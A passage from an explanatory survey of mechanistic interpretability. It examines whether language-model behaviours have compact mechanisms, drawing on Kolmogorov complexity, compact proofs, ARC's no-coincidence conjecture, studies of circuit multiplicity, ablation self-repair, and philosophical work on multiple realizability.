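Similar results exist for computations. *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (2024) proves that a random circuit of reversible logic gates almost never has an equivalent with far fewer gates. The possible saving is at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of bits. The theorem does not cover trained networks, because they are not random circuits.

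### Chaitin's limit

A counting argument shows that most long tables have no short description, but it doesn't identify which ones. In the 1970s, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved a limit on what can be proved about particular cases, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. For any consistent formal system with a fixed set of axioms and rules, there is some number L such that the system cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity exceeds L, although this is true of all but finitely many strings.

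Suppose the system could prove, for every L, that some specific string has complexity above L. One could then write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one showing that a string has complexity above L, and prints that string. The program only has to contain the system's rules and the number L, which takes about log₂ L bits to write down. For a large enough L, the whole program is shorter than L bits, yet it prints a string that, according to the proof it found, no program that short can print.

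The difficulty arises because some programs run forever and no general method can identify all of them. A short program that has printed nothing after a year might still print the string tomorrow. A claim such as "no circuit of up to ten heads matches GPT-2 small on these prompts" doesn't have this difficulty. Every candidate circuit finishes its computation, so an exhaustive search would settle the claim given enough time.

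Incompressibility and Chaitin's limit also assume a fixed programming language. Switching to another changes the length of every description by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. The constant matters little for extremely long strings, but it could be larger than a table of 3,322 bits. Someone could even design a language in which a single symbol stands for that table.

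Researchers have not agreed on such a language for neural networks, and they learn some of the units they use, such as sparse autoencoder features, from the model itself. To turn the analogy into a theorem about explanations, they would have to fix the language before looking at the model or count the feature dictionary as part of the description.

Even in a fixed language, the shortest description of a network may not explain how it works. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a training set. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed can reproduce its weights. The network therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, but the program doesn't show how it chooses a move.

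### Short proofs and loose guarantees

Proofs can also measure how much of a model's performance an explanation accounts for. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head. The models had to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

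The researchers first found that the head attends more strongly to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and copies what it attends to. They then wrote programs that use this knowledge of the mechanism to calculate a guaranteed lower bound on a model's accuracy. They used the amount of computation as the length of the proof.

| Proof | Understanding it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
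|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The model's separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The full mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. The cubic proof uses a mathematical property of these models to infer the answer on any sequence from simpler sequences with at most three different numbers. It is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof is shorter still because it treats groups of small numbers together and assumes the worst case in each group. Some of the 102 proof strategies simplified further, which lowered the guarantee to about 28 per cent in some cases and close to zero in others.

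Gross and colleagues describe the method as a pessimal ablation, because a proof must assume that the unexplained parts of the model take the values that would do the most damage. The more faithful the explanation, the less damage those values can do. Among proofs that approximated the head's attention with a single pattern, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models in which that pattern dominated.

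A short proof with a tight guarantee shows that a compact explanation accounts for most of the performance. If the guarantee is loose, the explanation may have left out something important, or the leftover errors may be small in practice but nobody has a short argument for why they stay small. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that in many networks there is no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up.

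These models also serve as a positive control because the researchers had already identified a simple mechanism in them. But the shortest proofs still guaranteed little, so a loose short proof is weak evidence that a model has no compact mechanism. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case, which gives a tighter figure but loses certainty.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

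ARC has worked on arguments of this less certain kind for several years. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed the test case of estimating how often a logic circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. A more ambitious idea is that any sufficiently striking regularity in a circuit has an explanation that someone could check.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* presents a conjecture that the center formulated in 2023. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn different inputs into different outputs, with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

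For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 would be expected to. The probability that none does is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits produce no such outputs for an obvious reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

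The conjecture is that there is an efficient program that checks a circuit using a hint. Every circuit with the property has some reasonably short hint that makes the program accept it, but the program rejects 99 per cent of random circuits whatever the hint. A hint only has to reveal structure that could plausibly produce the property, not prove that the circuit has it. This makes the conjecture much weaker than the claim that NP equals coNP, which would follow if the figure were 100 per cent. ARC doubts that NP equals coNP.

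ARC cares about the conjecture because a trained network's low error would also almost never happen by chance. But even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't imply that a compact mechanism exists. The hint's length can grow polynomially with the size of the circuit, and ARC guesses that it would be roughly proportional to that size, apart from slower-growing factors. For a network with billions of weights, the explanation could therefore run to billions of bits. ARC also doesn't require that people can understand the explanation, so a model could satisfy ARC's principle and still have no mechanism that a person could read.

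ARC acknowledges in the discussion of its post that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One commenter argued that most mathematical truths about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running them, and cited Kurt Gödel's theorem that some statements have only astronomically long proofs in a given system. ARC replied that a reason need not be a proof, and that the principle covers only coincidences so unlikely that nobody would expect a single example among all circuits of that size. Many facts that are true for no particular reason, such as a program stopping after exactly 100 steps, are not surprising enough to count.

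The evidence for the conjecture is limited. ARC experimented with small reversible circuits that had the property, and their structure was obvious. It also proved a simpler version of the principle, about graphs with far too many triangles, but concluded that this setting was too simple to be informative. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, it can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics. If it is false, ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

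In 2025, ARC turned to a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. ARC now has a method that uses a multilayer perceptron's weights to estimate its average output, and on average over random weights, this method is more efficient than sampling. Trained networks are harder because their weights have structure that the method would have to take into account. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial case of finding and using such structure, and calls continued failure "a huge red flag".

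An explanation can also exist but be infeasible to find, because cryptographic constructions can hide a program's structure even from someone who has all of its code. ARC therefore hopes to record a network's structure as it forms during training, so that researchers wouldn't have to recover it from the finished weights.

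## Many circuits for one behaviour

A search can also find many circuits for one behaviour. The six-node network on which one-at-a-time pruning failed has 16 circuits that give the right output. Repeated searches of language models also find circuits that produce the same behaviour but share few connections. Such results are evidence that the behaviour has no compact mechanism only under further assumptions, most of which are doubtful.

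### Degeneracy and redundancy

Biologists call this degeneracy, which Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally defined in 2001 as the ability of structurally different elements to do the same job. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* notes that the genetic code is degenerate because several codons, the three-letter units of DNA, can stand for the same amino acid.

Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, use "redundancy" to mean duplication by interchangeable parts. In an example from *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a boat with two engines has redundancy, while a boat with sails and oars has degeneracy. Bad fuel stops both engines, but a drop in the wind stops only the sails.

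Counting the parts that can do a job therefore doesn't show which property a system has. Paclet and Duprat argue that researchers must change the conditions and see whether the parts still behave alike. They cite a 2021 experiment on two circuits that drive the grinding teeth in a crab's stomach. The circuits behaved alike in normal conditions and under one disturbance, but differently under another.

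The best-known study of degeneracy in nerve circuits is about the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of three bursts of activity that helps move food through a lobster's stomach. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a circuit of three model neurons and seven synapses. They tried five or six strengths for each synapse and five or six versions of each neuron, for a total of 20,250,000 combinations. Of these, 4,047,375 produced the bursts in the right order, and 452,516 also matched recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features, such as the length of each burst.

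All but one of the synapses took every tested strength somewhere among those 452,516 circuits. The exception never took the strongest setting and had one of the three weakest in 99.9 per cent of the circuits. It is also weak in real animals. The speed of the rhythm depended largely on which version of the pacemaker neuron the circuit had. So the circuits varied widely but shared some properties, and all were compact. The comparison with language models is limited because each simulated circuit represents a whole network in a different animal, while researchers find many circuits inside a single trained model.

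### From many circuits to none

The argument from degeneracy to absence goes like this:

1. Many different circuits pass every test for the behaviour.
2. Circuits that pass the same tests have an equal claim to be the mechanism.
3. They can't all be the mechanism, so none of them is.
4. The behaviour therefore has no compact mechanism.

One small circuit within the stated limits refutes the claim that a behaviour has no compact mechanism. Finding fifty such circuits refutes it just as well, so they can't be used as evidence for that claim. Having many circuits only means that nobody should call one of them "the" circuit for the behaviour.

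A model may have a mechanism for a behaviour even if several circuits pass the tests equally well. An explanation is identifiable if the accepted tests single it out, just as a parameter in statistics is identifiable if the data can single out its value. When the tests don't single out one circuit, the model may still use only one of them. The circuits may also work side by side, which would make each of them part of the mechanism. Or they may share the same few essential connections and differ only in the unnecessary ones.

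The argument is harder to dismiss if an explanation has to be complete as well as faithful. A small circuit that leaves out parallel routes then fails, and the combination of all the routes could be far too large to count as compact. Whether it is depends on how many routes the intact model uses, which is hard to learn from circuits run in isolation.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tests identifiability in networks small enough for researchers to list the candidates. The main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to read each of these 85 as a series of logic gates by checking which gates were consistent with each neuron's activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

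They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates. For each algorithm, they swapped activations between inputs and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the intermediate gates. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements, so the tests could not show which algorithm the network runs or where it runs it.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had fewer spare neurons. A language model is far larger than these networks but also has to compute far more, so it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

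None of this is evidence against compactness, since the whole XOR network has only six hidden neurons. The counts are also high partly because the tests are easy to pass. XOR has only four input combinations, and many gates can fit the same four activations.

The researchers leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or steer a model could accept any explanation that serves the purpose. The choice of explanation matters more for working out what the model will do in new conditions, because circuits that give the same outputs on the tested inputs may give different ones there.

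### Two circuits with 4 per cent in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small, using a search that penalises connections used by earlier circuits. On the Mary-and-John task, it found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the distinct connections in the two combined.

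Chen and colleagues conclude that no single circuit is responsible for the behaviour. But their circuits overlap more than the 4 per cent suggests. Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46 connections, half as many as these two did. After 20 searches, 11 connections still appeared in every circuit, although the search penalised such overlap and 20 random circuits would almost certainly share none. Those 11 connections alone produced the right name more than 90 per cent of the time.

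The researchers found that three of the 11 connections reach 86.7 per cent on their own. These run from the input through the first MLP layer to one late attention head, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed that head as a negative name mover, which pushes down the names it attends to. In the three-connection circuit, the head no longer receives the inputs that direct its attention, so it probably attends to every word equally. It would then push "John" down twice and "Mary" once, which is enough for "Mary" to score higher. If so, the circuit does the task well but works differently from the full model, where other heads steer attention away from "John".

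Chen and colleagues argue that the model can do without even these three connections. When they excluded all three, their search found no circuit above 80 per cent on the whole task, but it found good circuits for each order of the names separately, which is an easier problem. If every prompt has the form "Mary and John … John", the right answer is always the first name, and a circuit can find it by position without detecting repetition. The experiment therefore doesn't show that anything can replace the three connections on the original task.

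The 20 circuits together cover 7,382 connections, nearly a quarter of the model's total. The stricter argument for absence requires a figure of this kind, but this one probably includes many connections that a search kept by accident. It also depends on what the circuits have to reproduce, since stricter tests leave less room for alternative circuits. When Chen and colleagues used another search method, Edge Pruning, to find circuits that only had to favour the right name, the least similar pair shared 6 per cent of their connections. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, the least similar pair shared 34 per cent.

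### One copying mechanism in 75 circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied how common the words in the prompts were. The model had to continue a repeated sequence, so after A B C D … A B C it should output D. They used four bands of word frequency and a mixed control condition. In each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC three times on fresh prompts for each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

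In the largest model, two circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped by 37 per cent on average, and two from the same band by 39 per cent. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search rather than from word frequency.

The circuits nevertheless worked on each other's prompts. Within a band, a circuit's accuracy on prompts from another run was 99 to 102 per cent of its accuracy on its own prompts. Transfer between bands was less even. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words scored 92 per cent on common words, but circuits from common words scored only 72 per cent on rarer ones. The researchers attribute the difference to size, because the circuits from rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others.

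Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The models' internal states were also interchangeable. When the researchers replaced the state at the final word with the state from a prompt in another band, the four larger models gave that prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time.

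A stricter core, containing only the connections that appeared in all five conditions, recovered only 14 to 71 per cent of the circuits' accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. The researchers attribute this to alternative routes. If either of two connections is enough, some searches keep one and some keep the other, so neither appears every time. The strict core can therefore shrink as a model gains alternative routes, even if the computation stays the same.

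The core also has a recognisable function. Some of its heads attend to the previous token, and others, called induction heads, use that information to find the earlier sequence and copy what followed. In the largest model, the core includes all 25 heads that show the attention pattern typical of induction. One sentence can therefore describe the main steps in all 15 circuits from that model, although the circuits average more than 2,000 connections each. The mechanism looks compact if we count types of head but not if we count connections.

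Bayat Makou and colleagues have direct evidence that the search is unstable and that several circuits can pass the same tests. They do not claim to have shown that the model itself contains several independent routes. Showing that would require ablating whole circuits in combination. Their positive control suggests that the tests would have detected two cleanly separate mechanisms.

### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

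Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, kept the task and model fixed, again using the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, and varied the analysis. Mahale combined different search objectives, ablation methods, metrics, size thresholds and prompt samples, among other choices, all taken from published work. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about how large it is and which layers dominate it, similar to what a company might file with a regulator.

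Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced an acceptable circuit. Two of these circuits picked at random led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, at 41 per cent, described a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next, at 28 per cent, described a small circuit mainly in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections.

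Differences in size account for much of this. A third of the circuits had 10 connections, and 27 per cent had 10,000. A circuit of 10 connections can overlap with one of 10,000 by at most 0.1 per cent, even if the larger circuit contains all of it. When Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits of the same sizes.

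An early-layer statement and a late-layer statement may also describe different parts of the same mechanism. The published circuit for this task begins with heads in early layers that detect the repeated name and ends with heads in late layers that copy the other name. A search that recovers only part of this circuit could produce either statement.

Mahale also checked whether the circuits got the same prompts right. On average, two circuits agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, barely more than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale takes this as evidence against Bayat Makou and colleagues' suggestion that searches merely sample different versions of one mechanism.

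### Why the two studies disagree

The circuits in the two studies differ greatly in quality. Every circuit that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in the four larger models kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy. The smallest circuits in Mahale's study averaged 51 per cent accuracy, about the same as guessing between two names, so there is no reason to expect them to succeed on the same prompts.

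These weak circuits probably passed because of the metric. About half of the circuits came from analyses that used comprehensiveness, which normally measures how much performance the model loses without the circuit, not what the circuit can do alone. The search methods also differed, with Mahale ranking connections by gradients and Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly using ACDC. When Bayat Makou and colleagues gave a gradient-based method the same number of connections as ACDC, its circuits recovered at most 15 per cent of the prompts in the four larger models.

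Even when two circuits are accurate, a kappa near zero is weak evidence that they use different mechanisms. Kappa depends on whether the circuits make the same errors, and two rough copies of one mechanism could fail on different borderline prompts. If two circuits are each right on 95 per cent of prompts and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90 per cent of prompts, but their kappa is zero.

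The same arithmetic weakens one of Bayat Makou and colleagues' results. They report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of prompts in the four larger models. But those circuits had average accuracies of 88 to 96 per cent, so they would agree on 79 to 92 per cent of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. On this measure, the two studies may not conflict. The case for a single copying mechanism depends on the transfer tests, the shared core and the swapped internal states, which have no equivalent in Mahale's study.

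Researchers could settle the question by running those tests on circuits from Mahale's analyses. They would select circuits of similar size that do the task well on their own, then check whether these circuits work on new prompts and whether the connections most of them share are enough to do the task. Mahale's interpretation would be much stronger if no shared set of connections were enough and the circuits failed on each other's prompts. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M but had not done so by August 2026. The repeat will use the same task and nearly the same settings, so it will show whether the result holds for another model, but not why the two studies disagree.

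### All subsets of twelve neurons

In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change requires and whether other neurons could produce it. Yavuz tested three smaller models on two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. The model has to identify the main character as Simba, then his father's killer as Scar.

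For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote them with their values from a simpler prompt that asked only for the intermediate answer, such as Simba. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

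These separate subsets were less common when the model was confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the intermediate answer. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and treats the pattern as exploratory.

Separate subsets should also be rarer when the model is confident, because the neurons' effects roughly add up and a subset has to cancel the whole margin to change the answer. For two separate subsets to do so, the 12 neurons together need a combined effect of roughly twice the margin, which is harder to reach when the margin is large. Failing to find separate subsets in a confident model is therefore weak evidence that it relies on one particular set of neurons. Neurons outside the 12 might also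 be enough to change the answer.

### Self-repair and misleading necessity tests

A necessity test removes a component and measures whether the behaviour gets worse. It can miss an important component if the rest of the network makes up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. The backup name movers in the Mary-and-John circuit are an example, and *The Hydra Effect* similarly describes later layers compensating for an ablated one.

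Suppose a head adds 2.0 to a logit difference of 3.5. A researcher ablates it, and later heads respond by adding 1.9. What the researcher measures is

drop in performance = direct contribution − compensation,

or just 0.1. The head looks unimportant although it normally supplies more than half of the effect.

Parallel routes can hide a component's importance even if nothing responds to the ablation, as when a later component can work with input from either of two heads. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The same problem affects pruning algorithms, because removing one route makes the other essential. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, small differences between prompts can then determine which route survives.

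A researcher who ablates every component separately might find that none matters much and conclude that the computation is spread across the whole network. Testing that conclusion requires ablating several components together. If the behaviour comes from many small contributions, performance should fall gradually as more components are removed. If a few components with backups produce it, performance should barely change until the last backup is removed, then collapse. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, few enough to test them all, but 487,344 groups of three, so to go beyond pairs researchers need some idea of which heads back one another up.

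Cutting any one of the three connections that Chen and colleagues found left the full model's accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. Anyone who tested the connections only one at a time would have wrongly concluded that all three were unnecessary. Simple backup doesn't fully explain the result, because the connections form a single chain and one cut already breaks it. Chen and colleagues don't explain why a second cut does so much more damage.

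Researchers can avoid some of these errors with path patching, which holds the other heads fixed so that they can't compensate. Denoising can also reveal routes that are sufficient but not necessary.

Ablation can also make a component look more relevant than it is. In a separate experiment, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero while the model answered questions about capital cities. The margin between the right and wrong answers fell by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other questions also had almost no effect, because those values barely changed between questions. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about the particular city. Zeroing enough such neurons could make a behaviour seem to depend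 on much of the network even when the mechanism specific to it is small.

### Looking for a class of circuits

Different runs can return different circuits, so researchers need several runs to tell the stable parts from the rest. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend doing at least three runs, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the connections that appear in most of them. In their largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three runs on the same frequency band.

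The runs should differ in more than their prompts. In Mahale's study, the choice of metric had the most influence on how often the statements differed, and the sample of prompts had almost none. Arbitrary details of the algorithm can also matter. ACDC normally works through the heads in each layer in numerical order, although the numbering has no meaning. When Chen and colleagues varied the order, the circuits contained 608 distinct connections in total, and only 174 of these appeared in every circuit.

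Researchers also need to test exactly the connections they selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' study, this raised the strict core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, which hides the core's incompleteness and much of the difference between circuits.

The search could end with a class of equivalent circuits instead of a single one. For example, if any of four heads can detect the repeated name and any of three can copy the other name, one sentence describes twelve circuits. The description can stay short when the alternatives perform the same operation, even if the circuits together cover much of the model. But if each alternative works differently, the description grows with every one, and a complete explanation may exceed any reasonable size limit. To find out whether they work the same way, researchers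 can change the conditions and see whether the alternatives still behave alike, as Paclet and Duprat recommend in biology.

Anyone who wants to claim that a circuit is absent should also vary the settings. More than half of Mahale's combinations returned no acceptable circuit, even though Wang and colleagues had published a circuit for the same behaviour in 2022. The failure rate was 0.3 per cent with comprehensiveness as the metric and 78 per cent with sufficiency, which normally measures how well a circuit performs on its own.

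## The same behaviour built in different ways

Two models can produce the same behaviour by different mechanisms. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, and since the 1960s they have argued about what it means for the relation between mind and brain. Their arguments help in assessing claims that a mechanism is absent, because they show that a difference between systems implies little about any one of them.

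### Pain in people and octopuses

In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that every mental state is a physical-chemical state of the brain. For pain, a defender of the theory has to name one physical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in when they feel pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Because the theory covers every mental state, one counterexample would refute it. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that one exists, and suggested hunger, which mammals and octopuses share. He proposed instead that pain is a functional state, defined by how it depends on sensory inputs and other states and by what it leads to. Systems made of quite different materials can share such a state.

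Putnam conceded that this was an empirical claim that could be wrong. Octopuses and mammals evolved almost identical eyes from different kinds of cells, so evolution could also have arrived at a single physical basis for pain.

Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to sciences such as psychology and economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Fodor accepted that every event these sciences describe is a physical event, but denied that each of their categories matches a category in physics. If pain has many physical forms, a law linking it to physics would have to list them all, joined by "or", and Fodor thought it very unlikely that such a list would be useful in physics. The argument still allows for mechanisms in individual animals. An octopus has some physical mechanism for hunger, even if it isn't the human one.

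David Lewis replied that such identities always apply to a particular kind of system, just as a winning lottery number applies to a particular week. Pain could be one physical state in people and another in molluscs. Similarly, temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but something else in a solid or a plasma, and physicists still regard it as a textbook reduction. In 1992, Jaegwon Kim defended "local reductions", which explain a mental state separately for each type of physical structure. The equivalent for neural networks would be to explain how one architecture adds numbers without claiming that every architecture does it that way.

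Other critics doubted that multiple realization is common. In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that philosophers had described mental states coarsely (any animal's hunger counts as hunger) but brain states finely, which exaggerated the differences. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argued that multiple realization requires two systems to do the same job in relevantly different ways. Two corkscrews would have to pull the cork by different mechanisms, not just differ in colour. They concluded that real cases are rarer than most philosophers had assumed.

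### The clock and the pizza

The best-studied case in neural networks is modular addition, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Many of these networks arrange the numbers around a circle, with the number a at angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/59. The networks differ in how they combine the points for the two numbers being added.

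The clock algorithm adds the two angles. This requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points, which attention can do. The network then gives each candidate answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest for the right answer.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The midpoint of 8 and 8 is at 8, on the opposite side. Both sums equal 4, and the midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 4 lie on the same line through the centre. The network therefore has to identify the line, which takes only absolute values, and an MLP layer can easily compute those. The score is

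|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it causes errors when two numbers lie opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. One pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with a single circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

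Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention was learned and how much was fixed to treat both inputs equally. Networks tended to learn the pizza algorithm when attention was mostly fixed and the clock algorithm when it was mostly learned. In wider networks, the switch to the clock required a larger share of learned attention.

Both algorithms are compact, so the difference between the networks is not evidence that either lacks a compact mechanism. But it shows the risk of searching one model only for a mechanism found in another. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the pizza network, the clock formula explained about 75 per cent of the variation in its scores, while the pizza formula explained 99 per cent. A researcher who had tested only the clock formula could have wrongly concluded that the network had no compact mechanism.

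Many networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34 per cent arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later detailed analysis. It is not yet known whether these networks have compact mechanisms.

### One algorithm or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, just as two programs can do the same search with different data structures. They base their account on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each first-layer neuron follows a wave of one frequency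 and is active only when the answer falls in a certain set. Each set contains many numbers, but neurons with different frequencies pick out different sets, and only the right answer fits them all well. Across a wide range of settings, McCracken and colleagues could replace the neurons' inputs with fitted waves without reducing accuracy.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. In a clock network and a pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues, they grouped the neurons by frequency and analysed a whole group at once. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in the first layer, and the points formed the disc that the pizza algorithm predicts.

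This is strong evidence about the first layer of neurons, but Zhong and colleagues also measured the outputs. Their pizza network gave the right answer a higher score when the two inputs were close together on the circle, and their clock network showed no such pattern. The networks could therefore start the computation in the same way and finish it differently. Bechtel and Mundale's point about coarse and fine descriptions applies here, because the networks look alike if we compare their sets of possible answers but different if we compare how their scores depend on the inputs.

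### Two accounts of group multiplication

In a related dispute, researchers gave conflicting accounts of the same kind of network. The network takes two permutations, or reorderings of a list, and has to output the permutation that results from applying them in succession. A list of five items has 120 permutations. Mathematicians call the full set of permutations a group, and combining two of them is group multiplication.

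Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in 2023 that the networks turn both input permutations into matrices, multiply them, and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer. This would work because one can assign a matrix to every permutation so that combining two permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The main evidence was that each neuron's weights came from a single irreducible representation, which is a family of such matrices that cannot be split into smaller ones.

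Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that the networks sort permutations into sets called cosets. One such set contains every permutation that moves the first item to third place. A neuron's two inputs cancel when the answer belongs to its set. Otherwise, the neuron raises the scores of permutations outside the set. Together, many neurons give the right answer the highest score.

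*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both accounts were right about individual neurons, but neither explained precisely how the neurons combine to produce the answer. The missing structure was a small set of vectors that the matrices merely rearrange. In a common case with lists of five, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's weights have this structure exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so five vectors require 25 neurons.

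This also solved a puzzle in the earlier work. Networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, even though both use matrices of the same size. The rarer one needs at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five items and tested the accounts by converting them into proofs of a network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues had used this method on networks that find the largest of four numbers.

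| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets alone | 0% | Not reported |
| The combined account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

Results for individual networks varied widely around the average of 50.4 per cent. The combined account guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. Inspection showed that 45 per cent of the networks departed from the account, for example because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. These networks still fitted both earlier descriptions of individual neurons, so those descriptions could not have revealed the difference.

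Ablations and similar interventions were poor at distinguishing between the accounts. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be right, and the results still supported it. Stander and colleagues had warned that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly, because several theories can fit the same observations.

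The original disagreement came largely from two incomplete descriptions of one mechanism, though it looked like two mechanisms producing the same behaviour. The networks that Wu and colleagues could not explain may be a better example of multiple realizability, since they learned the same task from the same data and differed from the others in identifiable ways. But the combined account's failure to explain those networks doesn't show that they lack a compact mechanism.

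### Mechanisms above the level of neurons

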